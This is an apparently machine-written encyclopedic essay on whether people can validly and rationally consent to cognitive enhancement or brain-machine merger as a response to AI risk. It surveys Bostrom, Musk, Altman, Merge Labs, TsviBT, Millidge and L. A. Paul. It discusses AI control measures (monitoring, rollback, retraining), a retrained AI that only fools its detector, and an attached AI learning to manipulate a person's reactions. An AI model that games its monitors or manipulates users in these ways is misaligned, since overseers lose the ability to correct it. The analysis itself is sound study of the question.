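# Consenting to cognitive enhancement or merger with machines as a response to AI risk

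## What the proposals are and what consent requires

Cognitive enhancement and human–machine merger are two proposed responses to the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Proponents argue that machines may soon exceed people at every kind of thinking and may not share human values. Instead of relying on a machine, proponents suggest raising human minds to the same level or joining them to the machines, so that the most capable minds will start out caring about what people care about.

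The plan tries to avoid the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it. Alignment is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their aims directly, so nobody can yet check with confidence what aims a system has acquired.

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities above their normal level with drugs, genetic changes, brain stimulation or devices. Merger goes further by connecting a human mind to a machine so closely that the two think as one system. Either could change what the person wants as well as what they can do, which makes consenting to it more unusual than consenting to knee surgery.

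### Inheriting values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the idea within AI safety theory in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds that far outperform humans in nearly every field. Its chapter on control distinguishes limiting what such a mind can do from influencing what it is motivated to do, and lists four methods of influencing motivation. Two short guides to the chapter are *Superintelligence 14*, a summary for an online reading group, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

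Direct specification means writing the right rules or goals into the system. The usual example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Danaher pointed out that a robot following the first law, which forbids it to let any human come to harm through inaction, could decide to put everybody into an induced coma. Domesticity means giving the system narrow goals, as with an "oracle" that only answers questions. Even an oracle might need vast resources to be sure of its answers, and it would have to agree with us about what counts as a small impact. Indirect normativity means having the system carry out a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection, though even a small error in that procedure could be disastrous.

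Augmentation avoids the problem of designing a mind's values. *Superintelligence 14* describes the approach as to "begin with a creature with desirable motives, then make it smarter". Nobody has to write down what humans value, or devise a procedure for discovering it, because the starting mind already has values from evolution and upbringing. Danaher wrote that the obvious candidate is a human being or a group of them, but also warned that augmentation would enlarge the starting mind's flaws along with its gifts, and could corrupt a mind that began well. Augmenting someone like Florence Nightingale might turn out wonderfully, but augmenting someone like Hitler would not. The reading-group summary has a similar reservation, saying that brain emulations are likely to have human desires, "at least at the start".

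The method is also unavailable if engineers build a superintelligent machine from scratch before anyone has enhanced a human very far. The augmentation strategy is therefore partly a proposal to enhance people before building such machines. Merger fits the strategy less neatly because it joins a person to an AI system that already exists. Only the human part inherits its motives, so somebody still has to get the AI system's motives right by one of the other methods.

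Unlike a machine designed from scratch, which does not exist before its makers choose its motives, a human candidate already exists, has plans and attachments, and can refuse. This further difference is what makes consent necessary. Danaher set the ethics aside ("Ignore, for now, the ethics of doing this"), which was fair in a post about control, but whether anyone may carry out the plan depends on them.

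### Four routes and who must agree to each

With drugs and brain stimulation, an adult chooses to alter their own brain. A stimulant pill or a weak current through the scalp changes attention or alertness for some hours, and the person feels the effect and can stop. Consent is easiest for these methods because people can try them and compare the effect with their normal state. These methods also offer the smallest gains of the proposals, and hardly anyone in this debate expects a pill to let a person keep up with a superintelligence.

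In genetic selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's genome and ranks the embryos by a statistical predictor of intelligence, and the parents choose which one to implant. The parents are choosing who will exist rather than changing an existing mind, so only they can agree to the procedure. The benefit also takes about two decades to arrive, because the child must first grow up. Torres (2026) reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predict superintelligence within five years. If they are right, embryos chosen today will still be children when it arrives.

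A brain-computer interface is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or both, and links it to a computer. The best-known maker is Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Vance, in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, describes its first human implantation, in January 2024: a surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, so that a paralysed man could move a cursor by intending to. Such a device reads commands the brain already issues and does none of the person's thinking. Merger would need far more, with information passing both to and from much of the brain. The recipient must consent to something less fixed than a drug, because the maker can keep changing the software after the surgery.

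The most radical route is brain emulation, or "uploading", which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If it succeeded, the mind might at first be much as before, but its operators could then speed it up, copy it or edit it. The person can consent before the scan. When the emulation and any copies of it woke, they would remember agreeing, but nobody would have asked them since. According to Torres, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

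### From Moravec to Merge Labs

Some people wanted to merge with machines before merger was proposed as a safety measure. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 of machines growing into something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants", and expected human minds to move out of their bodies and into code. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) presents the attraction as escape from Darwinian evolution and from death. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea as the singularity, notably in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Torres quotes Kurzweil telling people who would choose not to upgrade themselves that "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate."

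Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, proposed merger as a defence against AI. In a 2018 interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he compared humanity's prospects with those of the other primates after *Homo sapiens* outsmarted them, when only a few survived in small corners of the world, some of them in zoos. Neuralink's long-term aspiration was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Musk repeated this at the company's public launch in July 2019, where, Vice reported, he said that "this is not a mandatory thing" but also that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind." Medical treatment would come first, but Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described it as a stepping stone to merger. By August 2024, in remarks covered by Fortune (2024), Musk was arguing that people communicate at a few bits per second while an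 AI could communicate at terabits per second, so for the AI, a conversation with a person without an implant would be "like talking to a tree". He said augmentation would wait until thousands of patients had used the implants for years at low risk.

Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has since given a more definite timetable. He told a conference in Seoul that the company envisions an otherwise healthy person receiving an implant in "about three to four years", according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Musk called AI safety the company's primary objective in court testimony, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

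Altman gave a different reason for merging in *The Merge*, a 2017 essay. Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) and fade away. Altman used "merge" very loosely in the essay. It might mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot", and Altman thought it had already begun with phones and social media feeds. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that uploading was "the full-on-crazy version", and added, "I'd love that." Because the term covers everything from phone use to uploading, it is easy to claim that the merge is under way but hard to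 identify when anyone agrees to it. Altman still described the process as gradual in a June 2025 blog post, quoted by TechRadar, writing that "the merge happens slowly".

Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the programme, compares these statements with a post of 1 May 2026 in which Altman said OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The post is in tension with the earlier texts, which describe humans designing their own descendants. But Torres goes too far in concluding that "by Altman's own account" those who do not merge face slavery and elimination. In the 2017 essay, Altman warns of conflict between species and then calls for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

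Neither Musk nor Altman gives a reason in these statements to expect the merged mind to keep human values. A faster channel helps people keep up with a machine whatever goals either has, and being on one team is the intended result of a merger. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a commentator's case for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", likewise focuses on humans keeping their grasp on the world. A beginner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum does offer a reason. In it, Strad suggested that an AI that was part of us would have aims "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if we had programmed them in. This is an intuition, as Strad acknowledged, but the strategy needs it to be true.

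Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a narrower use for enhancement. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt to building superintelligence and suggests making some humans more intelligent in the meantime, since they might solve the alignment problem where present researchers cannot. These people would need to be better scientists but not superintelligences, so the change in each could be much smaller than Moravec or Kurzweil had in mind. It would still have to leave their purposes intact, because the rest of humanity would be taking their word that a machine was safe.

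Merge Labs, named after the idea, launched publicly on 15 January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and lists Altman among the six co-founders "in a personal capacity". The company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*, which interviewed all the founders except Altman. They think electrodes reach too little of the brain. Their first line of research is to detect neurons' activity with ultrasound, which penetrates many centimetres into tissue, and to add proteins that attach to the neurons and strengthen the signal. The company will not say how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing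 gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years".

The company's stated reasons have shifted somewhat since the 2017 essay. OpenAI's announcement presents the interface as a more natural way to use AI and does not mention any risk from AI. Blania told Core Memory that such a device was "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence) because it would make the technology meaningful to people. Like Neuralink, the company will begin with patients, and co-founder Sumner Norman expects no sharp break between treatment and later enhancement: "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum." Insider Monkey's *Sam Altman-Backed Merge Labs Picked Butterfly’s Chips for Brain Interfaces* reported in September 2026 that the company had chosen ultrasound chips from the imaging company Butterfly Network. The choice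 of chips does not resolve the hard biological questions that were open in January.

### Valid consent and rational choice

On the settled account in medical ethics and law, consent is valid when the person who gives it is competent, adequately informed and free from coercion. Competence is the ability to understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a decision. To be adequately informed, the person must be told what the procedure does, its risks, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Consent obtained through threats or deceit is not valid. The decision does not have to be a good one. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 expressly forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they decide unwisely.

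Two of the three conditions, adequate information and free choice, look doubtful for enhancement even without philosophical argument. Nobody can describe from experience what a greatly enhanced life is like, so people have little information on which to base consent. The proposers themselves also cast doubt on how free the choice will be. Musk's option is "not a mandatory thing", but people who decline it face the prospect of being left behind. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who anticipate that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* noted in May 2026 that no global framework governs elective implants in healthy people, so there is no established procedure to rely on either.

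Rational choice is a separate standard. On the usual account, a choice is rational when no available alternative has a higher expected value by the chooser's own values. To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × V(outcome)

P stands for the chooser's probabilities and V for how good the chooser considers each outcome. The formula doesn't specify where the values come from or whether anyone has pressured the chooser.

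A choice can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose a clinic offers a healthy engineer an implant. It tells her, truthfully, that there is a 70 per cent chance of a sharper memory, which she values at +10, and a 30 per cent chance of a lasting change of temperament that she would hate, which she values at −40. She values her life as it is at 0. Accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so by her own values she should refuse. She understands all this and nobody is pressing her, but she accepts because a friend's implant went well. Her consent is valid, but her choice is irrational. Now suppose that her employer threatens to dismiss her unless she accepts, and that she values losing the job at −20. Accepting is still worth −5, but refusing is now worth −20. Accepting is now rational, but her consent is invalid because she gave it under a threat.

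The engineer could do the calculation because she had figures for how good each outcome would be and judged both by the values she held before the operation. Someone considering a much larger enhancement may have neither advantage, because no one has lived the kind of life that would result, and the person who lives it may judge it by different values. This raises the questions of whether anyone in that position can decide rationally and whether the values the change is meant to serve would carry over into the resulting mind. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second, because someone could choose well by every standard available at the time and still become a mind that the rest of humanity has reason to fear.

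## Whether enhanced humans would be safer than machines

The plan to enhance people before anyone builds a superintelligent machine assumes that humans already have roughly acceptable values, that making them more intelligent need not change those values, and that abler humans could solve the alignment problem or remove the reason to hurry. It also requires the abler humans to arrive before the machine does.

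### What smarter people could do

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced humans would be safer than machines. Humans come "pre-aligned", in that they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Some very clever people are also very altruistic, and others have at least a chance of telling them apart from the "somewhat sociopathic". Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people "one or two steps beyond Einstein", who might recognise their own blind spots and get alignment right on the first attempt. They don't claim that this would be easy or certain. If alignment still proved too hard, smarter people might write better treaties, and rapid human progress in medicine and science would weaken the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

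Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic enhancement who posts online as TsviBT, gives a longer defence in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). He asks whether human intelligence amplification would raise or lower existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and applies Bostrom's reversal test. Under this test, anyone who thinks that raising a trait would do harm, but not that lowering it would help, needs a reason to believe that the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen finds it implausible that humanity's present intelligence is the safest possible level, and concludes that more would probably be safer.

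TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), a collection of reasons against the same position, contains a decent reply to this. Laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people of roughly the present intelligence, and they might not keep up with a fast change. The present level could then be safer than a higher one simply because society is used to it.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues more specifically that safety depends on intelligence more than destruction does. People trying to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, but those trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem in advance, which takes difficult new ideas. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps recklessness. TsviBT also expects smarter AI developers to see the danger more clearly and to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people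 who are plainly smarter and better informed than they are.

But enhancement would not necessarily give safety the extra intelligence it needs. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several ways the gains could go elsewhere. AI research has the money and prestige to attract clever people, and many of them can work on it in parallel. Alignment research is harder to divide up, and it depends on patience and humility, which IQ tests do not measure. Regulation mostly requires explaining, negotiating and giving people time to come to terms with the danger, and a few geniuses would not speed that up much. Even speeding up AI and alignment research equally would not help, because whichever was going to finish first would still finish first, only sooner.

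A commenter on that post suggested that intelligence may have little to do with strategic good sense, since millions of people alive today have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. This is weak evidence, because most clever people have other jobs and no particular reason to change them. The commenter called the question of how strategically competent an enhanced population would be "probably my most salient crux", meaning that a different answer might change the conclusion. TsviBT agreed that it was a good question, but still guessed that enhancement would be highly valuable, as would finding ways to influence other traits, such as good parenting.

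### Aligning people compared with aligning machines

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2025 that enhancing people would leave humanity with a harder alignment problem than the one it has now. He considers a plan in which laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from other cells, select and edit embryos by the million, and raise the chosen ones in artificial wombs. Spending $1 trillion, roughly the scale of spending on AI data centres, would produce 10 million enhanced people a year at a guessed cost of $100,000 each. They might have IQs of 300 or more, and everyone else would soon depend on their decisions.

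Beren thinks people are an unpromising starting point because they want power and status for themselves, the clever ones can plan elaborate betrayals, and power tends to corrupt them. He then describes six kinds of control that developers have over an AI but nobody has over a person.

The most basic argument for machines being safer is that developers know more about how they work. Developers know an AI's architecture, training data and learning algorithm, but nobody knows how the brain learns or represents reward. Geneticists would also need to know how genes shape character. They could study only correlations, few or no existing people would be at the extremes they were aiming for, and an experiment would take twenty years. Defenders of enhancement can answer that alignment is hard because developers can know how a system learns without knowing what it has come to want. The mechanism in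 humans is obscure, but there are billions of examples of how it usually turns out. This answer is weakest at levels of intelligence that no human has reached.

Monitoring is also easier with machines. Many AI systems write out their reasoning, and researchers can extract some information from their internal states without disturbing them. Brain scans reveal much less, and the person being scanned knows it is happening. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that people can follow each other's reasoning partly answers this, but sociopaths do fool people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also concedes that society would be worse at detecting when a greatly enhanced person was mistaken or lying.

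Developers choose what an AI learns from, but children learn from everything around them and often draw the opposite lesson from the one their teachers intended. A defender of enhancement could reply that people have never needed that much control to raise children into mostly decent adults.

Developers can also pause an AI, restore an earlier version of it, or put several copies through different training. Beren asks what a decent society would do if a tenth of an enhanced generation were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Most people have little objection to shutting down or retraining an AI, but the equivalents for humans are execution, imprisonment and brainwashing. The best reply is that enhanced humans would also lack some of the abilities that make an AI dangerous. They could not copy themselves onto a thousand computers or think at a hundred times human speed, so other people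 would have years to respond. This reply is more reassuring for a few dozen enhanced researchers than for 10 million new enhanced people a year.

When an AI misbehaves, its developers can adjust the whole model until the behaviour stops. The nearest equivalent for a brain would be crude stimulation of its reward system. But Beren himself acknowledges that an AI retrained this way may only have "fooled our detector", so the advantage of machines over enhanced humans is smaller than it looks.

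Developers can copy an aligned AI exactly, so they need to succeed only once, whereas every enhanced child would be different. Those differences could also make enhanced humans safer, because people who differ can notice each other's mistakes, while a hidden flaw in an AI is present in every copy. How well they would do this is uncertain. TsviBT worries that the first enhanced generation would form a close community and share the same errors.

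These six points all concern how well anyone could correct a mind with bad values. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about how wrong those values are likely to be at the start. If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* answers that augmented people would have "essentially the same brain architecture, emotions, etc., as the rest of us". They would be modestly smarter researchers, who would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into vast superintelligences. Beren is writing about a much larger change, so both sides could be right about the people they have in mind.

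A change small enough to be safe may be too small to help. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT aims for people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205, and advises against going further because of the unknown risks. About one person in a trillion would be that intelligent by chance, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived. So even this deliberately limited target is outside the range where we have evidence about how intelligent people behave.

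Beren also disputes that human biology makes people especially likely to hold human values. He argues that the morals people want an AI to have come mostly from culture and language, and often oppose our inborn selfish drives. Language models can learn these morals from text, he says, and current models already understand them well. As an objection to enhancement, this argument has two weaknesses. An enhanced child would grow up in the same culture and could learn the same morals, and a model could understand a moral rule without caring about it, as a fraudster can. Beren's stronger objection is that human values have shifted greatly through history, and that many past societies would regard ours as a moral decline. Enhanced people's values could drift in the same way, even if the enhancement itself didn't change them.

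### Intelligence without better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a related worry in 2008, then restated and defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). Their argument applies even if most enhanced people are not bad. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good, and scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would accelerate, makes weapons of mass destruction available to small groups and even individuals. In a large population, a few people will want to use them. Until someone learns how to improve human morals enough to prevent this, faster science is in one respect a change for the worse. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means if education is not enough.

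The number of enhanced people matters a great deal to this argument. Suppose each of N people has the same small probability p of being willing and able to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100,000, the result is 0.1 per cent for a team of 100, nearly 10 per cent for 10,000 people, and close to certainty for a million. A small team of carefully chosen people would be much safer than a large enhanced population. But choosing carefully means judging people by how they have behaved, which is possible for adults but not for embryos. TsviBT also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restrictions would be hard to enforce and morally dubious.

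Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. His main example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. Vaccination has saved far more people. Persson and Savulescu reply, more convincingly, that such opportunities are rare and depend on a threat that already exists, whereas most drivers could kill several people on any ordinary day. They compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card brings it down, but keeping it up means keeping nearly all of them in place.

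Harris is more persuasive when he argues that disasters do not require malice. Incompetence can be just as destructive, and he quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Diseases and asteroids are dangerous too. Better thinking helps against all of these, so Harris calls cognitive enhancement our best prospect of self-defence and argues that holding it back would lead to deaths every day. He also thinks that much immorality, such as racism, rests on false beliefs, so education and clearer thinking are themselves forms of moral enhancement.

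Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed to halt cognitive enhancement. They had said that faster science is worse in one respect but left open whether it is worse overall, and moral enhancement would itself depend on scientific advances. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, use the same point against them, arguing that opposing cognitive enhancement would hold back moral enhancement too. The remaining dispute is whether knowing better makes people behave better. Harris concedes that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and Persson and Savulescu reasonably ask how more knowledge would cure that.

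Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate, because anyone trying to improve a person's thinking must partly aim at certain moral goods. That may be true of a good education, but a clinic that ranks embryos by predicted IQ aims only at what the tests measure. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the possible result to a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

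TsviBT starts from the same idea as Persson and Savulescu, that harm is easier than help, but draws the opposite conclusion. More ability makes things worse if the main danger is a few malicious people, but it helps if the danger is well-meaning people getting a hard problem wrong. The risk from AI looks more like the second case, because a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its builders as well, and hardly anyone wants that. Engineered viruses are closer to the first case, and an enhanced population would be better at making those too.

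### Why merger is a different proposal

Genetic enhancement changes how a human brain develops, but the resulting mind still comes from human genes and a human upbringing. Merger connects a person to a company-built machine, and if the machine does a substantial share of the thinking, the person's motives are not enough to make the combined mind safe.

Large gains would be hard to get from an attachment that did no thinking of its own. TsviBT doubts that brain-computer interfaces would do much for creative problem-solving, because programmers do not know what the computer should compute for the brain. Current implants are also far from adequate. They provide fewer than 10,000 connections, whereas TsviBT guesses that a major effect would take more than a million, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Letting an AI learn what to send to the brain could get around the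 programming problem, but the attachment would then be a trained system whose aims nobody could check with confidence, the kind of system merger was supposed to protect people from.

Merger may therefore presuppose a solution to the problem it is meant to solve. If engineers can build an AI that reliably serves the person it is attached to, they have aligned that AI, and people could use it safely without surgery. If they cannot, merger would give an untrustworthy system access to a person's brain, and so to the judgement they would need to notice that something was wrong.

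A proponent could accept this and propose a more modest device, such as a memory aid or a fast calculator, that is simple enough for engineers to check and leaves all the decisions to the person. That avoids the circularity, but it would not let the person keep up with a superintelligence, which was Musk's reason for merging. A more ambitious reply builds on Strad's intuition that an AI that was part of us would share our aims. A direct link might let an AI learn from a person's immediate reactions, which could be a better guide to their values than anything they write down. But this is a proposal for training an aligned AI, and researchers would need to show that it worked before anyone relied on it. A system that aimed to produce approving reactions could also learn to alter the reactions. The circularity objection is strongest against a merger in which the AI does most of the thinking,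 and much weaker against a limited device under the person's control.

Two other proposals, linking human brains and emulating them, avoid adding a machine mind. TsviBT suggests linking two human brains, which might need about a hundred times fewer connections than adding wiring within one brain, which would need a million or more. In Helm-Burger's dialogue *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, a digital human is strictly an emulation of a human brain. An accurate emulation would start with only human motives. But TsviBT considers emulation the method most likely to distort values, because the deep brain structures that matter most to values are more varied than the cortex and would take more work to model, and engineers would fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work. Even partial success could give AI developers a major advance not limited by skull size.

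### Whether there is enough time

An embryo that a couple selects now, in December 2026, will turn 20 in 2047. It is also unlikely to become the kind of researcher that the strategy requires, because selection from a single batch of embryos can raise intelligence only slightly. The expected gain is roughly

gain = √(share of variation explained) × strength of selection

with the gain and the strength of selection both in standard deviations. According to TsviBT, genetic predictors explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which makes the square root about one third. Selection with a strength of ten standard deviations would therefore add about 3.3, or 50 IQ points. Reaching that strength would take methods such as repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory, and nobody yet knows how to make the resulting cells develop reliably into healthy babies. Beren warns that such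 sums assume genetic effects simply add up, which may fail at the extremes. He allows 15 to 30 years for the technology and at least 20 for the children to grow up, and with time for them to do the work he arrives at 40 to 50 years in all.

AI developers expect to be much quicker. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. In November 2026 his fellow co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Neither predicted superintelligence or a catastrophe. But if they are right, today's embryos will be toddlers at most when machines reach human level.

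TsviBT (2026) writes in *New cause area* that more resources could accelerate genetic enhancement, and suggested in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* that $200 million to $1 billion might make a strong form of it technically possible within five or ten years. Children born with the enhancement would still have to grow up. Defenders of genetic enhancement also doubt forecasts that AI will arrive soon, and point out that developing enhancement earlier is useful even if AI will probably arrive first.

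The size of that benefit depends heavily on when dangerous AI is forecast to arrive. Suppose that each year, if it has not yet arrived, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. The chance that it has not arrived after 40 years is 0.95^40, or 12.9 per cent, and after 50 years it is 7.7 per cent. If enhanced people would make the world safe as soon as they were ready, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points. That would be a large benefit for one research programme. With a yearly chance of 25 per cent, AI would probably arrive within two and a half years, in line with what Hassabis expects. Having enhanced people ready ten years sooner would then reduce the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points.

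The strongest answer on timing is therefore that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence first, so the time available for enhancement would depend on how long the halt lasted. TsviBT adds that delay "only helps if you have an out", and enhancement would give people a way to use the time. But the halt would have to last for decades, and enhanced people could not help bring it about because they would not have been born yet. The promise of enhancement might help a little if it persuaded some people that they could have the benefits of AI without the risk.

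Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. TsviBT estimates that editing genes in adult brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations of intelligence, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the brain's early learning periods have passed. The editing tools also damage DNA. Unlike an embryo, an adult could consent to the procedure, but the first adults to do so would have no earlier patients to ask about life afterwards.

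## Deciding without knowing what enhanced life is like

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that not knowing what life will be like after a change can make it impossible to choose rationally, and that sometimes even many earlier volunteers could not tell us what we need to know. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is mostly about ordinary life, especially the decision to have a first child, but it opens with a choice about becoming something other than human.

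### The vampire case

Paul retells the example in *Vampires and life decisions*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog. A person has one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. Vampires are strong, fast and immortal and have intense new senses, but they must avoid sunlight, sleep in coffins and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the person's friends, who used to have similar interests and views, have already become vampires and love it. They cannot explain why to a human: "You'll have to become a vampire to know what it's like."

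Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way. The usual example is Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and cannot know what seeing red is like until she leaves. An experience is "personally transformative" if it changes what someone most cares about. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both ways, but the argument about missing knowledge requires only epistemic transformation.

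Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey that shares the book's title, explains that the argument blocks the first step of the expected-value calculation, which is to give each outcome a value. According to Paul, part of an outcome's value comes from what it would be like to live through it, and people find this "subjective value" by mentally simulating the outcome. They can do that only if they have experienced something of the same kind. No human has experienced anything like being a vampire, so someone deciding whether to become one cannot give that outcome a value. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

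This differs from ordinary risk, such as the risk faced by the engineer who was offered a memory implant. She did not know which outcome she would get, but she knew how much she would like or hate each one. The would-be vampire could know exactly what was going to happen and still be unable to judge how good or bad it would be for them, so better probabilities would not help. Paul also thinks that refusing is no more rational than accepting, since the person cannot know what they would be missing.

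Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, limits the argument to people who decide based on what they think the new life would be like for them. It does not apply to a monarch who has a child purely to secure the succession.

### Applying the argument to enhancement

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's reasoning to enhancement. Their argument has three premises:

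1. A choice is rational only if the chooser considers sufficient substantial information.
2. Nobody can get sufficient substantial information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences, or lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases a person cannot, even in principle, make a rational decision (in the expected-value sense) to enhance themselves. To explain "substantial", they describe a game show in which a contestant picks one of two boxes, hoping for the larger prize. Knowing that one box is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny doesn't help the contestant until the host adds that purple boxes always hold more money.

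Lyreskog and McKeown's conclusion covers only very large increases in intelligence or moral feeling, and "hive minds" in which several people think together. They distinguish two kinds of gap in a chooser's knowledge. A contingently unbridgeable gap exists because information is currently missing, so more information could close it. A radically unbridgeable gap would remain whatever anyone told the chooser, because an unenhanced mind could not conceive of the enhanced state.

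Learning to swim involves at most the first kind of gap. Beginners do not know how swimming feels, but they can watch swimmers, ask them about it and decide sensibly whether to learn. Losing a limb changes a life far more, but researchers have interviewed many people who have been through it. No human has ever had an IQ of 500, so researchers cannot interview anyone about what it is like.

The lack of data on what it is like to have an IQ of 500 is only a contingent gap, because the first person to have one could start answering questions. To show that the gap is radical, Lyreskog and McKeown have to argue that the answers would not help. They cite the "overview effect", a profound change of outlook that many astronauts report after seeing the Earth from space. Decades of reports have reduced the uncertainty about it, but new astronauts still seem to find the experience transformative. Lyreskog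 and McKeown conclude that nobody could ever know enough about it beforehand.

But astronauts' reports help a trainee decide whether to go to space, because they give some idea of how good or bad the experience might be, even though they don't convey what it is like. Many astronauts came back with a stronger attachment to the Earth and to humanity, while Buzz Aldrin came back to "no sense of calling" and struggled with alcoholism for years.

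The argument therefore depends on what "sufficient substantial information" means. If it means knowing what the experience is like, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is doubtful, because people may be able to choose well using other evidence. If it means knowing roughly how good the outcome would be, the first premise is plausible, but the second needs an argument. Lyreskog and McKeown call the second premise "strictly speaking a matter of definition", which is true only on the first reading.

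Their argument is stronger for very large changes. They cite Bostrom's suggestion that a greatly enhanced mind might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a beetle's. A beetle could not even estimate the value of human life from reports of it. The modestly enhanced researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares want would be much less mysterious to us, since they would share most of our experiences. The argument is a stronger objection to a full merger or an upload.

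Unlike Paul, Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that someone can rationally stay as they are, because they know their present life and how they value it. They admit that a critic could say comparing two options requires knowing about both. The critic seems right if the aim is to maximise expected value. A more cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, might favour refusal, but not necessarily if refusing left the chooser exposed to a catastrophe caused by AI.

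They do not want governments to ban transformative enhancements, and see no reason to treat enhancement differently from becoming a parent or flying to the Moon, which society allows, unless it causes substantial harm in other ways. They recommend that people decide with help from a wider group, as some patients with dementia already do. A clinic could also tell volunteers truthfully that nobody knows what the result will be like. That might be enough for valid consent, which does not require the choice to be rational, but volunteers still could not judge how much the result would be worth to them.

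### Testimony, similar experience and imagination

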